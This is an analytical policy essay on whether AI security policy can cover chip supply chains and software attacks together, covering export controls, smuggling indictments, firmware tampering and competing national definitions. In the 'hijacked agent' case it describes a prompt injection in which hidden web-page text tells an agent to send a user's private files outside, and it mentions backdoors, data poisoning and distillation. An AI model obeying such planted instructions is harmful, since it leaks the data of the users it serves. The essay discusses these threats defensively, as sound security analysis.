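# Whether national AI security policy can cover hardware supply chains and software attack surfaces together

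## What AI security policy is asked to protect

AI security policy is the part of government policy meant to keep artificial intelligence, and the equipment and data it depends on, working and out of hostile hands. It covers very different jobs. One is protecting the hardware supply chain, meaning the firms and routes through which chips, servers and their parts reach a user. An inspector who checks where a crate of servers is really going does this work. Another is protecting the software attack surface, which is all the points at which an attacker can try to influence, enter or extract something from a running system. This is the work of an engineer who tries to stop a chatbot from obeying instructions hidden in an email.

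People disagree about whether one policy can cover both hardware and software partly because they disagree about how much it should protect. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, treats chips, software, data and models as one supply chain. She warns that too broad a definition leaves nobody knowing what to do first, while too narrow a definition misses risks. She recommends that the government state which components each of its initiatives covers, which supports a shared list of components but only loosely supports a shared policy. Her colleague Sherman (2025) gives a reason to prefer a broad definition in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, arguing that policymakers focused on training data around 2017 and on model weights more recently, and that focusing on one component at a time risks unbalanced rules. The practical objection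 to combining the two areas is that inspecting hardware shipments does nothing about malicious instructions hidden in text, and people who are good at one task are rarely good at the other.

Many organisations also don't know what they depend on. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78 percent of surveyed workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. The sample was tiny (18 people from 13 organisations), but it included people from defence, finance and government.

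### The layers, from chip to agent

An AI system rests on a stack of other things, and each layer offers an attacker something different.

The bottom layer consists of accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. A few companies, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, make the advanced ones, so a war or an embargo could cut off the supply. A buyer can also obtain chips under a false name. An attacker can alter the hardware, most usefully by changing its firmware, the built-in software that starts a component before the operating system loads. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centers, because altered firmware can survive a reinstalled operating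 system and even a replaced disk. Unaltered chips have weaknesses too. If a GPU's memory still holds one customer's data when the next customer's job begins, the second customer may be able to read it.

The next layer is data centres and cloud services. An attacker with site access can damage servers or steal from them, and one without it can target the water or electricity supply. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40 percent in 2024. Many organisations rent this layer, so strangers share machines. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in which users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the model protected from theft and sabotage, and the data centre operator has to guard against malicious code from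 either. Their draft leaves power, cooling, the physical site and the supply chain to separate work, so standards writers have divided the work of securing even a single kind of building.

Data is the third layer. Attackers can steal training data or poison it by planting examples that teach a model something its developer did not intend. Sherman counts seven data components, including training data, model weights and the interfaces through which other programs reach a model. He finds that ordinary measures such as encryption and access control would deal with many of the risks. Poisoning has to be dealt with by filtering, because the developer collects the bad examples itself.

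Policy is also asked to protect the model itself. A training run produces a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. RAND, an American research institute, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation and says a thief would have almost unrestrained ability to abuse them. Attackers can also get in through the software around the model. In December 2022 they uploaded a malicious package that imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, and it stole information from the machines of people who installed it.

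The top layer is applications, including AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can read mail, run code or place orders with little supervision. An agent is worth attacking because of what its owner lets it do. Guo and Tomlinson class agents as potential "insiders", alongside employees and contractors, because agents also have legitimate access that they could use to cause harm. Misuse at this layer often requires no break-in, since a customer can ask a working system for help with something harmful.

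### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has long sorted harms like these under three properties. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, restate them for AI:

- **Confidentiality** is the secrecy of weights, training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs. Theft of the weights breaks it.
- **Integrity** means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure. A backdoor breaks it: a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and can later set off.
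- **Availability** means that the system works when its users need it. Flooding a data centre with requests until it stops responding breaks it.

An attacker can break one of these properties without affecting the others. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original running as before, and a backdoored model may stay secret and never go down. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets too little attention, while companies mostly protect availability on their own because outages cost them money. That seems right for ordinary outages, but it is less clear that customers will pay a provider to prepare for a blockade.

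Plexal and Oxford's researchers want to judge AI supply chains by explainability, fairness, robustness, reproducibility and accountability as well. They have a case, since a model can be secret, untampered and online and still be unfit for its job. But the longer list extends AI security to most of AI policy, which is the dilution Brackett warns about.

A bigger limitation of confidentiality, integrity and availability here is that they describe a system's security from its owner's side, without specifying who should own it. A smuggled accelerator can have all three properties to a high degree for the people who receive it.

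### Denial, protection and supply assurance

So governments have aims that the classic properties only partly capture, and it helps to name them separately.

*Denial* keeps a rival from obtaining a capability. The Justice Department's March 2026 announcement *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the official American reasoning: the computing power of advanced accelerators is so strategically important that transferring them to China "poses an unacceptable risk to national security".

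*Protection* covers the three properties by keeping a system from being stolen, tampered with or disabled. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in defence and intelligence, requires agencies to ensure that no adversary or "commercial entity" can disable an AI system that US personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The company that supplied the model therefore counts as a possible source of harm.

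*Supply assurance* keeps needed components and services available in a crisis. The same directive calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". Availability in the technical sense concerns a system that already exists, while supply assurance concerns whether anyone could build or repair the next one. The weak point may be ordinary equipment. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* examines the electrical equipment that data centres need, a shortage of which can delay construction even without an attacker.

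A single part can raise two of these concerns at once. Some data-centre components come from China, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats them both as a route for tampering and as a supply that an adversary could restrict. Some remedies address only one of these risks. Inspecting every part would catch some tampering but would not keep parts arriving. A stockpile would help during a stoppage, but it could contain parts that someone altered before they were stored. IAPS recommends moving production to more trusted places, which would help with both risks but would cost money and take years.

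The aims can also conflict between countries. When one government denies chips to another, the second has a supply-assurance problem, and so may allies who wonder whether they will be cut off next.

### Five cases

The following cases separate the aims more sharply than definitions do.

| Case | Harm | Attacker | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The front company** buys an accelerator for an embargoed buyer | A rival gains computing power | The buyer and its brokers, perhaps with help inside the seller | Manufacturer, resellers, export enforcement |
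| **The altered server** arrives with changed firmware | Spying or sabotage from beneath the operating system | Someone with access to the factory or the delivery route | Manufacturer, shipper, and the buyer on delivery |
| **The hijacked agent** reads hidden instructions on a web page and sends out private data | Loss of secrets | Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it | Model developer, agent's builder, and whoever sets its permissions |
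| **The copied model**: many accounts query a model to train an imitation | A rival gains capability cheaply | A competing developer | The company that serves the model |
| **The rented chips**: a restricted company hires computing power in a third country | A rival gains computing power, though no chip reaches it | The customer, possibly behind a subsidiary | Cloud operator, host government, exporting government |

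The front company is the best documented. According to the March indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, using false papers that named it as the end user. A logistics firm then repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To satisfy auditors, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. The manufacturer was best placed to stop the scheme, but one of its co-founders, a senior executive there, was allegedly running it. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces a new indictment in December that adds another defendant. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*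 (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that prosecutors say he financed purchases for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a separate case of alleged false paperwork and shipments through third countries. These are all accusations, but if they are accurate, the servers worked as designed throughout, and a security engineer examining one would have found nothing wrong.

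In the case of the altered server, the intended customer receives a machine that has been tampered with. A favourite target is the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators monitor and reconfigure a server even when the server is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in one set of controller firmware and built nine working exploits. It warns that a compromised controller can give hidden, lasting access to a whole fleet of servers. Most buyers never check for tampering, but *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype that would let them. The manufacturer stores a verifiable record of the machine's components inside the machine, and the buyer confirms that the record is authentic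 and compares it with the components present. Both have to take part, and the comparison offers little protection against a compromised manufacturer because it relies on the manufacturer's record.

An agent can be hijacked even when every piece of hardware is genuine and every customer is lawful, and customs checks play no part in preventing it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a line, invisible to human readers, telling the model to find the user's private files and send them to an outside address. The model receives both the request and the page as text, and may follow the hidden instruction. Engineers call this prompt injection. Guo and Tomlinson say that fixing the model alone will not solve the problem, and recommend limiting what the system can access and filtering its inputs and outputs.

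Copied models are harder to classify. In distillation, an imitator sends a model huge numbers of questions, saves the answers, and trains a smaller and cheaper model on the pairs, without taking the original model's weights. Each query may look like ordinary use, and only someone who can compare logs across accounts can see the pattern. NSPM-11 treats distillation as a protection problem and directs defence and intelligence officials to help willing companies secure their models against it. But the damage is a rival's gain in capability, which is the kind of harm that denial is meant to prevent.

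None of the five is purely a matter of supply assurance, but their remedies tend to make it a concern. A buyer who returns an altered server needs a replacement, and a government that bars a supplier has to ask who else makes the part.

Rented chips pose a different problem for a policy of denial than the front company does. Renting is a normal way to get computing power. A restricted company can sign a contract with a data centre abroad, send its data over the network, train a model there and download the weights, while the chips stay where their lawful owner installed them. The cloud operator is the obvious party to notice, since it knows which company, or at least which subsidiary, pays the bill. But it may not know what the customer is computing. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps data encrypted and isolated while a chip works on it, even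 from the data centre's own staff. This is good protection for a hospital or bank renting the same machines, but it would also hide a restricted company's work from the operator, and a policy of denial relies on the operator to spot that work.

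## How governments define AI security

Whether a restricted company's work on rented chips is a failure of AI security depends on how a government defines the term. The United States has the most explicit definition, in NSPM-11, the White House directive of 5 June 2026 on AI in defence and intelligence. Section 6(c) defines "AI security", and section 6(d) defines the "AI technology stack" to which it applies. Both definitions apply only within the memorandum, so they put no duty on a hospital or a chip exporter. But they do cover hardware and software together, listing chips and servers alongside models and applications.

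### The American definition, clause by clause

The definition opens with "the application of appropriate protection mechanisms". This describes an activity, so an agency could practise AI security diligently and still have insecure systems. "Appropriate" leaves the level of protection open. Under the memorandum, defence and intelligence officials are to write baseline practices that would set that level. The mechanisms need not be technical. Elsewhere the memorandum mentions contract clauses, staff vetting and the physical security of data centres.

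The mechanisms apply "across the AI technology stack", which has five layers. The hardware layer includes "chips, servers, accelerators, data center storage, cloud services, networking, etc." The others are data pipelines and labelling systems, AI models and systems, the security measures that guard those models and systems, and applications. Because security measures are a layer, an attack on the software that monitors a model counts as an attack on the stack, even if the attacker never touches the model. Agents don't appear by name, but they fit easily under systems or applications. Electrical equipment and the machines that make chips don't appear either. The "etc." might cover a data centre's transformers, but it less plausibly covers the chip factories in Taiwan that most advanced AI systems depend on.

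The definition's stated purpose is "to ensure the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems". These are properties of AI systems, so a chip matters because of the system that runs on it. Altered firmware threatens the integrity of any model on the server, so the altered server falls within the definition. Accelerators stored in a warehouse, however, are not yet part of an AI system and hold no confidential data. The clause also doesn't mention an attacker, so taken literally it includes a flood that shuts down a data centre.

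The last clause, "from design through deployment", covers the period before a system goes live, when someone could poison its data or tamper with its servers. It is less clear about the end of a system's life. A retired model's weights can still be worth stealing, but a strict reader could argue that the definition no longer covers them.

### Why a chip sale falls outside it

Suppose an American company sells a working accelerator to a buyer in a rival country. The sale discloses no American secrets, involves no tampering, and takes no American model offline. On a plain reading, it therefore breaches nothing that the definition protects, and a law against it would not be an AI security measure. NSPM-11 itself has no provision on export controls.

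It is reasonable to defend export controls on the grounds that a rival may use a chip to train a model that breaks into American systems. But if the definition counted withholding the chip as an early protection mechanism, it would have no clear limit, because electricity, engineers and published research also help a rival train models. The wider reading could also be defended on grounds of scarcity, since a chip sold abroad can't go to an American laboratory, and in a shortage that might delay an American system. But a sale to a close ally would have the same effect, so this argument doesn't distinguish rivals from allies.

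Denial would serve some of the memorandum's aims. Its opening section promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and demands a supply chain that nobody can sever in a conflict. Both are aims of the directive as a whole and fall outside the definition of AI security. The memorandum also tells intelligence agencies to study threatening foreign AI technologies across the same technology stack. The same list of components therefore applies to protecting American systems and monitoring foreign ones, but the term "AI security" covers only the protection. This is close to Brackett's recommendation that governments state which components each initiative covers.

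Model weights differ from chips in that stealing a copy both breaches confidentiality and gives a rival the capability, so guarding the file achieves both protection and denial. Distillation is harder to classify. The memorandum classes it as an attack, but the imitator receives only answers that the company's own system sent. This breaches confidentiality only if a model's abilities count as secret along with its weights. The memorandum seems to treat them as secret, but its definition doesn't settle the question.

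### Accidents and attacks

Academic definitions usually begin by separating security from safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm, and security as withstanding deliberate attacks while preserving the same three properties listed in NSPM-11.

A message sent over a noisy line illustrates the difference between protecting against accidental changes and protecting against deliberate ones. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver can recalculate it to see whether noise has changed anything. An enemy who alters the message can defeat this by calculating a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that the enemy can't reproduce without a secret key. The same applies to firmware. A plain checksum will catch a corrupted download, but it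 won't stop someone who can replace both the firmware and the checksum.

Lin and colleagues say a security problem needs an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. They count computing infrastructure as an asset, so their definition also includes hardware. The front company case has an adversary and very valuable assets, but the company exploits a weakness in the seller's checks on its customers, and its scheme doesn't depend on any flaw in the AI system. This definition therefore excludes denial too, though for a different reason. It also excludes the flood at the data centre, because a flood has no intentions and so can't be an adversary.

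In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, borrows another test from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Under this test, safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. Both tests class a hijacked agent's loss of private data as a security problem, but they conflict when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing letters. The fraud is deliberate, which suggests security, but the system is harming its environment, which suggests safety.

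The distinction between safety and security matters to policy partly because the two call for different skills, as Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They also argue that security is often a precondition for safety. Zhao gives an example from self-driving cars. Engineers may show that a car has a safeguard for every hazard they have identified. If an attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and changes the threshold at which the car recognises an obstacle, the engineers' argument fails even though their hazard analysis was sound. A reviewer who checks only whether the list of hazards is complete will miss this vulnerability.

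Zhao concludes that joint analysis requires separating the concepts first and then studying how they affect each other. He cites a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams work fairly independently and exchange information at set points. The framework suggests that a policy can coordinate hardware and software specialists in the same way, without requiring either group to do the other's work. However, this evidence comes from engineering, where both teams want the same machine to work. A team that denies chips to a rival and a team that keeps chips running don't have a common goal of that kind.

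### Britain's change of name

The United Kingdom gives "AI security" nearly the opposite meaning from NSPM-11. On 14 February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), said the institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office.

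Almost everything on that list is harm that people do with AI. The institute covers attacks on AI systems mainly through partners, including the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, whose expertise extends to the security of AI. Chips and their suppliers don't appear. Zhao cites the renaming as vivid proof that "safety" and "security" mean different things, but it fits his own directional test badly, because the institute took the word "security" while it went on studying harm that flows outward from AI. The test of intent fits better, because weapons-makers and fraudsters act on purpose, but it doesn't fit the whole remit. Kyle's letter also includes risks that come "from the models themselves", without a malicious user, and these would count as safety risks under both tests.

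People disagreed about whether more than the institute's name had changed. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) likewise describes the remit as what the team had always worked on. But *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, from the technology site eWeek, called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. Each side has a point. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of human control. The 2025 remit plainly drops part of that promise, though the scientists may not have spent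 much time on that part.

### The European Union's rule for products

Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses the term "cybersecurity" and makes it a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The article names attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It treats accidents separately from attacks, covering errors and faults in a paragraph on robustness.

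The EU AI Act's security rule applies to products. It requires that AI systems resist subversion by outsiders, including once they are in use, so hardware matters when someone could attack the system through it. According to the Act's preamble, providers should take the underlying computing infrastructure into account where appropriate. Compliance does not depend on who bought the chips or whether a rival also has some. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems NSPM-11 addresses. Combining the American and European definitions would cover more systems than either does alone, but would still provide no rule on chip sales.

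### One word in Chinese, several in Korean

Chinese technical writing uses the word *anquan* for both safety and security. Zhao complains that the research field "safety-security co-assurance" translates into Chinese as something like "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance". He wants researchers to keep *anquan* for safety and adopt *anbao*, a word already used for guards and diplomatic protection, for security. He accepts that the titles of existing laws and standards will not change.

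TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), China's main policy document on AI security, uses the word broadly. TC260 is the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards. The framework covers model theft, backdoors, poisoned data and adversarial attacks, as well as biased output, threats to "ideological security" and AI that escapes human control. Under supply chains, it warns that certain countries may use export restrictions to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", cutting off chips, software and tools.

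China's definition covers the chip trade from the position of a country facing restrictions. The Chinese framework treats an American embargo, which American officials justify on national security grounds, as a security risk, as it does backdoors. It recommends attention to the supply-chain security of chips and prompt repair of software and hardware flaws. It also says Chinese companies should follow export-control requirements when they provide models and algorithms abroad. The framework therefore covers securing supply, protecting systems and, to a small extent, restricting foreign access to technology. NSPM-11's definition does not cover all three.

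China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers many risks but gives little guidance about priorities. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the second version, issued in September 2025, and think the important question is how the Communist Party ranks them. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, but the framework is not binding. The second version gives more attention to weapons of mass destruction, openly released models and loss of human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists supply-chain security among the framework's governance measures. The second version also adds five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a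 summary by a European standards project in China. These grades may eventually give some indication of which risks take priority.

China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) uses "security" broadly in its requirements for public chatbots and similar services. A binding standard would be a better guide to practice than a framework, but this one's enforceability is uncertain. The standard's original English title uses the word "security", but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. Developers must reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard also requires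 regular inspection for backdoors. An earlier Chinese standard covered hardware too. CSET notes that it called for a supply-chain security assessment of what underlies the models.

Outsiders can easily read their own concerns into *anquan*. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, published in Chinese and English. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as a case of imagined convergence and cautions against assuming that China worries about the same risks as the West. Vocabulary probably explains only part of why Chinese policy treats safety and security together. As Zhao says, Chinese researchers know that the two differ, and a government that wanted separate policies could write them with a few extra words.

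Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*), the security of information and systems (*boan*) and national security (*anbo*), but South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, leaves a gap between them. Article 4 excludes AI for national defence and security, on the assumption that other agencies deal with it. The act never uses the word "cybersecurity" and has no specific measures against hacking, so protection from attack has to come under its general safety duties. A separate consultative group on AI and national security began work in March 2025. *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a clearer legal basis for defence uses and an institution devoted to national security threats. It examined the act after its passage in January 2025 but before it took effect a year later, so later rules may have filled some of the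 gap.

### The five cases under each definition

In this table, "yes" means that the harm falls within the definition, whether or not the government does anything about it.

| Definition | Front company | Altered server | Hijacked agent | Copied model | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US**, NSPM-11 | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear: the directive calls it an attack, but the weights stay secret | No |
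| **UK**, institute's remit | No | No: work for partner agencies | Unclear: the remit stresses crimes that use AI | Unclear: the institute could test the copy | No |
| **EU**, Article 15 | No | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Unclear: the original works as before | No |
| **China**, Framework 1.0 | No: the embargo is the listed risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, as theft of a model's functions | No |
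| **South Korea**, AI Basic Act | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| **Lin and colleagues** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as extraction of a model | No |

Definitions of AI security divide the cases by whether someone has interfered with a system, much more than by whether the problem lies in hardware or software. The altered server and the hijacked agent get the same answer in every row except the British one, although the first is a hardware problem and the second is caused by hidden text. The front company and the rented chips get a "no" in every row, although one involves smuggled goods and the other an ordinary service contract. A policy built on the American definition could easily cover both chip tampering and the manipulation of agents, but it would need a separate aim for export control.

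The column for copied models is the hardest to fill in because the answer depends on what a developer is entitled to keep secret. Lin and colleagues list the extraction of a proprietary model as an attack on the model. China's framework refers to the theft of a model's "functions" as well as its parameters, which arguably covers distillation. Article 15 names confidentiality attacks, but its general test is whether an outsider has changed how the system behaves, which someone copying a model does not aim to do.

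Commentators use the term "AI security" more loosely than the legal texts do. CSIS researchers discuss American export controls as a way to strengthen AI security, and many officials would probably accept that usage. The researchers also warn that the controls could disrupt South Korea's supply of high-performance chips. Used this loosely, the term covers both the controls and the harm they could do to an ally, so a government that adopted it would have to specify which it meant.

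### The complaint that the term is narrowing

Some specialists in attacks on machine learning think the problem is how people now use the term "AI security", whatever the definitions say. For years they studied how to make models misbehave or leak data, and few people in AI safety paid attention. Interest has since grown, but they find that much of it now focuses on protecting the companies that own the technology rather than the technology itself. It concerns keeping hostile states, above all China, from stealing the models of frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable systems.

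A laboratory could keep its weights completely secret and still sell a model that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Guarding the weights requires access controls, vetted staff and well-defended networks. A model that leaks private data is harder to fix than ordinary software because there may be no code to patch. The developer may have to retrain the model or change its standing instructions, and sometimes the owner has to accept the risk.

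NSPM-11 partly supports the complaint. Its provision on industry partnerships concerns "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", and much of the help it offers, such as threat intelligence, staff vetting and better defences for data centres, would go to large developers. But the provision also includes joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and other sections require methods for testing the AI that agencies use. The directive does little for a bank whose AI agent leaks customers' records, but because the directive is about defence and intelligence, that omission is weak evidence of a general narrowing.

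There is also a reasonable case for starting with the laboratories. Stolen weights cannot be recalled, so a single theft could give an adversary a leading model permanently, whereas many hijacked agents will do damage that their owners can repair. This case weakens as governments use the same models in sensitive work, because an adversary who can steer a ministry's agent with a planted document may not need to steal the model. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that the vulnerabilities of frontier models could themselves threaten national security once defence agencies use them.

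## Chip export controls

Chip sales fall outside the American definition of AI security, but controlling them is the main way the United States tries to deny AI capability to rivals. An export control legally requires exporters to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American system.

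### How a control works

Suppose a distributor wants to ship servers containing Nvidia H200 accelerators to a data centre in Malaysia. It first checks whether the goods are on BIS's control list. Advanced AI chips are listed under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its performance, and the H200 is far above the threshold. The rules apply even though the chip is made in Taiwan, because they also cover foreign products made with American technology.

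The distributor then checks the destination and the buyer. It needs a licence to ship these chips to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, and since November 2026 it has needed one for Malaysia too. It also needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, if the company that owns the data centre, or that company's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China. Separate rules restrict sales to companies on a blacklist called the Entity List, and sales for military, nuclear or missile uses.

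If an export needs a licence, BIS and other agencies review the application under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while "case-by-case" review starts without that presumption. This policy matters as much as the list, since a chip that is almost unobtainable under a presumption of denial can be fairly available under case-by-case review.

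Export controls still apply after a chip is delivered. A buyer who resells it or puts it to a different use may need a new licence. Enforcement then depends on sellers' records, audits, tips and prosecutions, such as the March 2026 case involving servers in unmarked boxes.

### Scoring a chip

The performance threshold uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

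MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the formula's factor of 2 counts these two steps separately. Manufacturers usually publish a speed that already counts both, so the score is usually that speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest counts. Manufacturers also advertise faster speeds that assume the chip can skip many zeros, but the calculation ignores those.

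BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sets two limits for chips going to China: a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory. The table applies both limits to the manufacturers' published specifications and uses the B200 as the Blackwell chip.

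| Chip | Speed on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia H200** | 1,979 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| **AMD MI325X** | 2,615 | 2,615 × 8 = 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| **Nvidia B200** | 4,500 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The AMD chip is under the performance limit by less than half of one percent. The rule lists it and the H200 as examples of chips below the limits, so officials probably set those limits to fit existing products.

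Memory bandwidth has its own limit because TPP doesn't measure it. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly to generate an answer, so a chip with modest processing power and fast memory can still run models well. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules, had a TPP of only about 2,400 but faster memory than the much more powerful H100.

Export controls begin well below the January limits, at a TPP of 4,800 for the main category of data-centre chips. The H200's TPP is more than three times that, so an exporter still needs a licence to send one to China. Those limits determine only whether BIS starts from a presumption of denial.

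### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. They restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the processing power of its A100 but had slower connections. A CSIS report of March 2025, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), quotes BIS's assessment that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

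A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the rules. According to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, the amendment dropped connection speed as a test, so a manufacturer could no longer avoid the controls just by slowing the connections. It also extended the licence requirement to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions. One exception let a single recipient obtain up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also created a control on model weights and attached security conditions to some data centres. On 13 May 2025, two days before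 most of the rule's requirements took effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

However, BIS left the text of the Diffusion Rule in place, which caused confusion. The rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies' foreign operations into the same section as its new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether the old one still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states that the old requirement had applied throughout. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap, and suggests that Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell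 chips without licences in the meantime.

The January 2026 rule had by then relaxed the policy for sales to China itself. An applicant for case-by-case review must certify, among other things, that:

- its sales to China won't delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from American customers;
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much processing power, in that model of chip, as American customers have received since it went on sale;
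- the recipient has adequate physical security and checks who its own customers are;
- neither the chips nor remote access to them will go to military users;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment.

These conditions put all three policy aims into one licence. The cap and the military exclusion serve denial, the priority for American orders serves supply assurance, and the security requirements serve protection. So the aims can share an instrument, at least on a small scale. BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year, few enough for an official to examine each one. The conditions do not address whether a model running on the chips resists attack.

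The relaxation also raises money through import duties. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through American territory first, and a presidential proclamation issued the same day put a 25 percent duty on such chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exports of the H200 to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore remained under a presumption of denial, even though the company's headquarters in Beijing could apply to buy the same chip under case-by-case review.

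### From selling chips to renting them out

According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore lawfully rent chips to a customer who could not have bought them.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that freedom. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking who will use the computing power. The Treasury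 and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to a BIS press release (2026). The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

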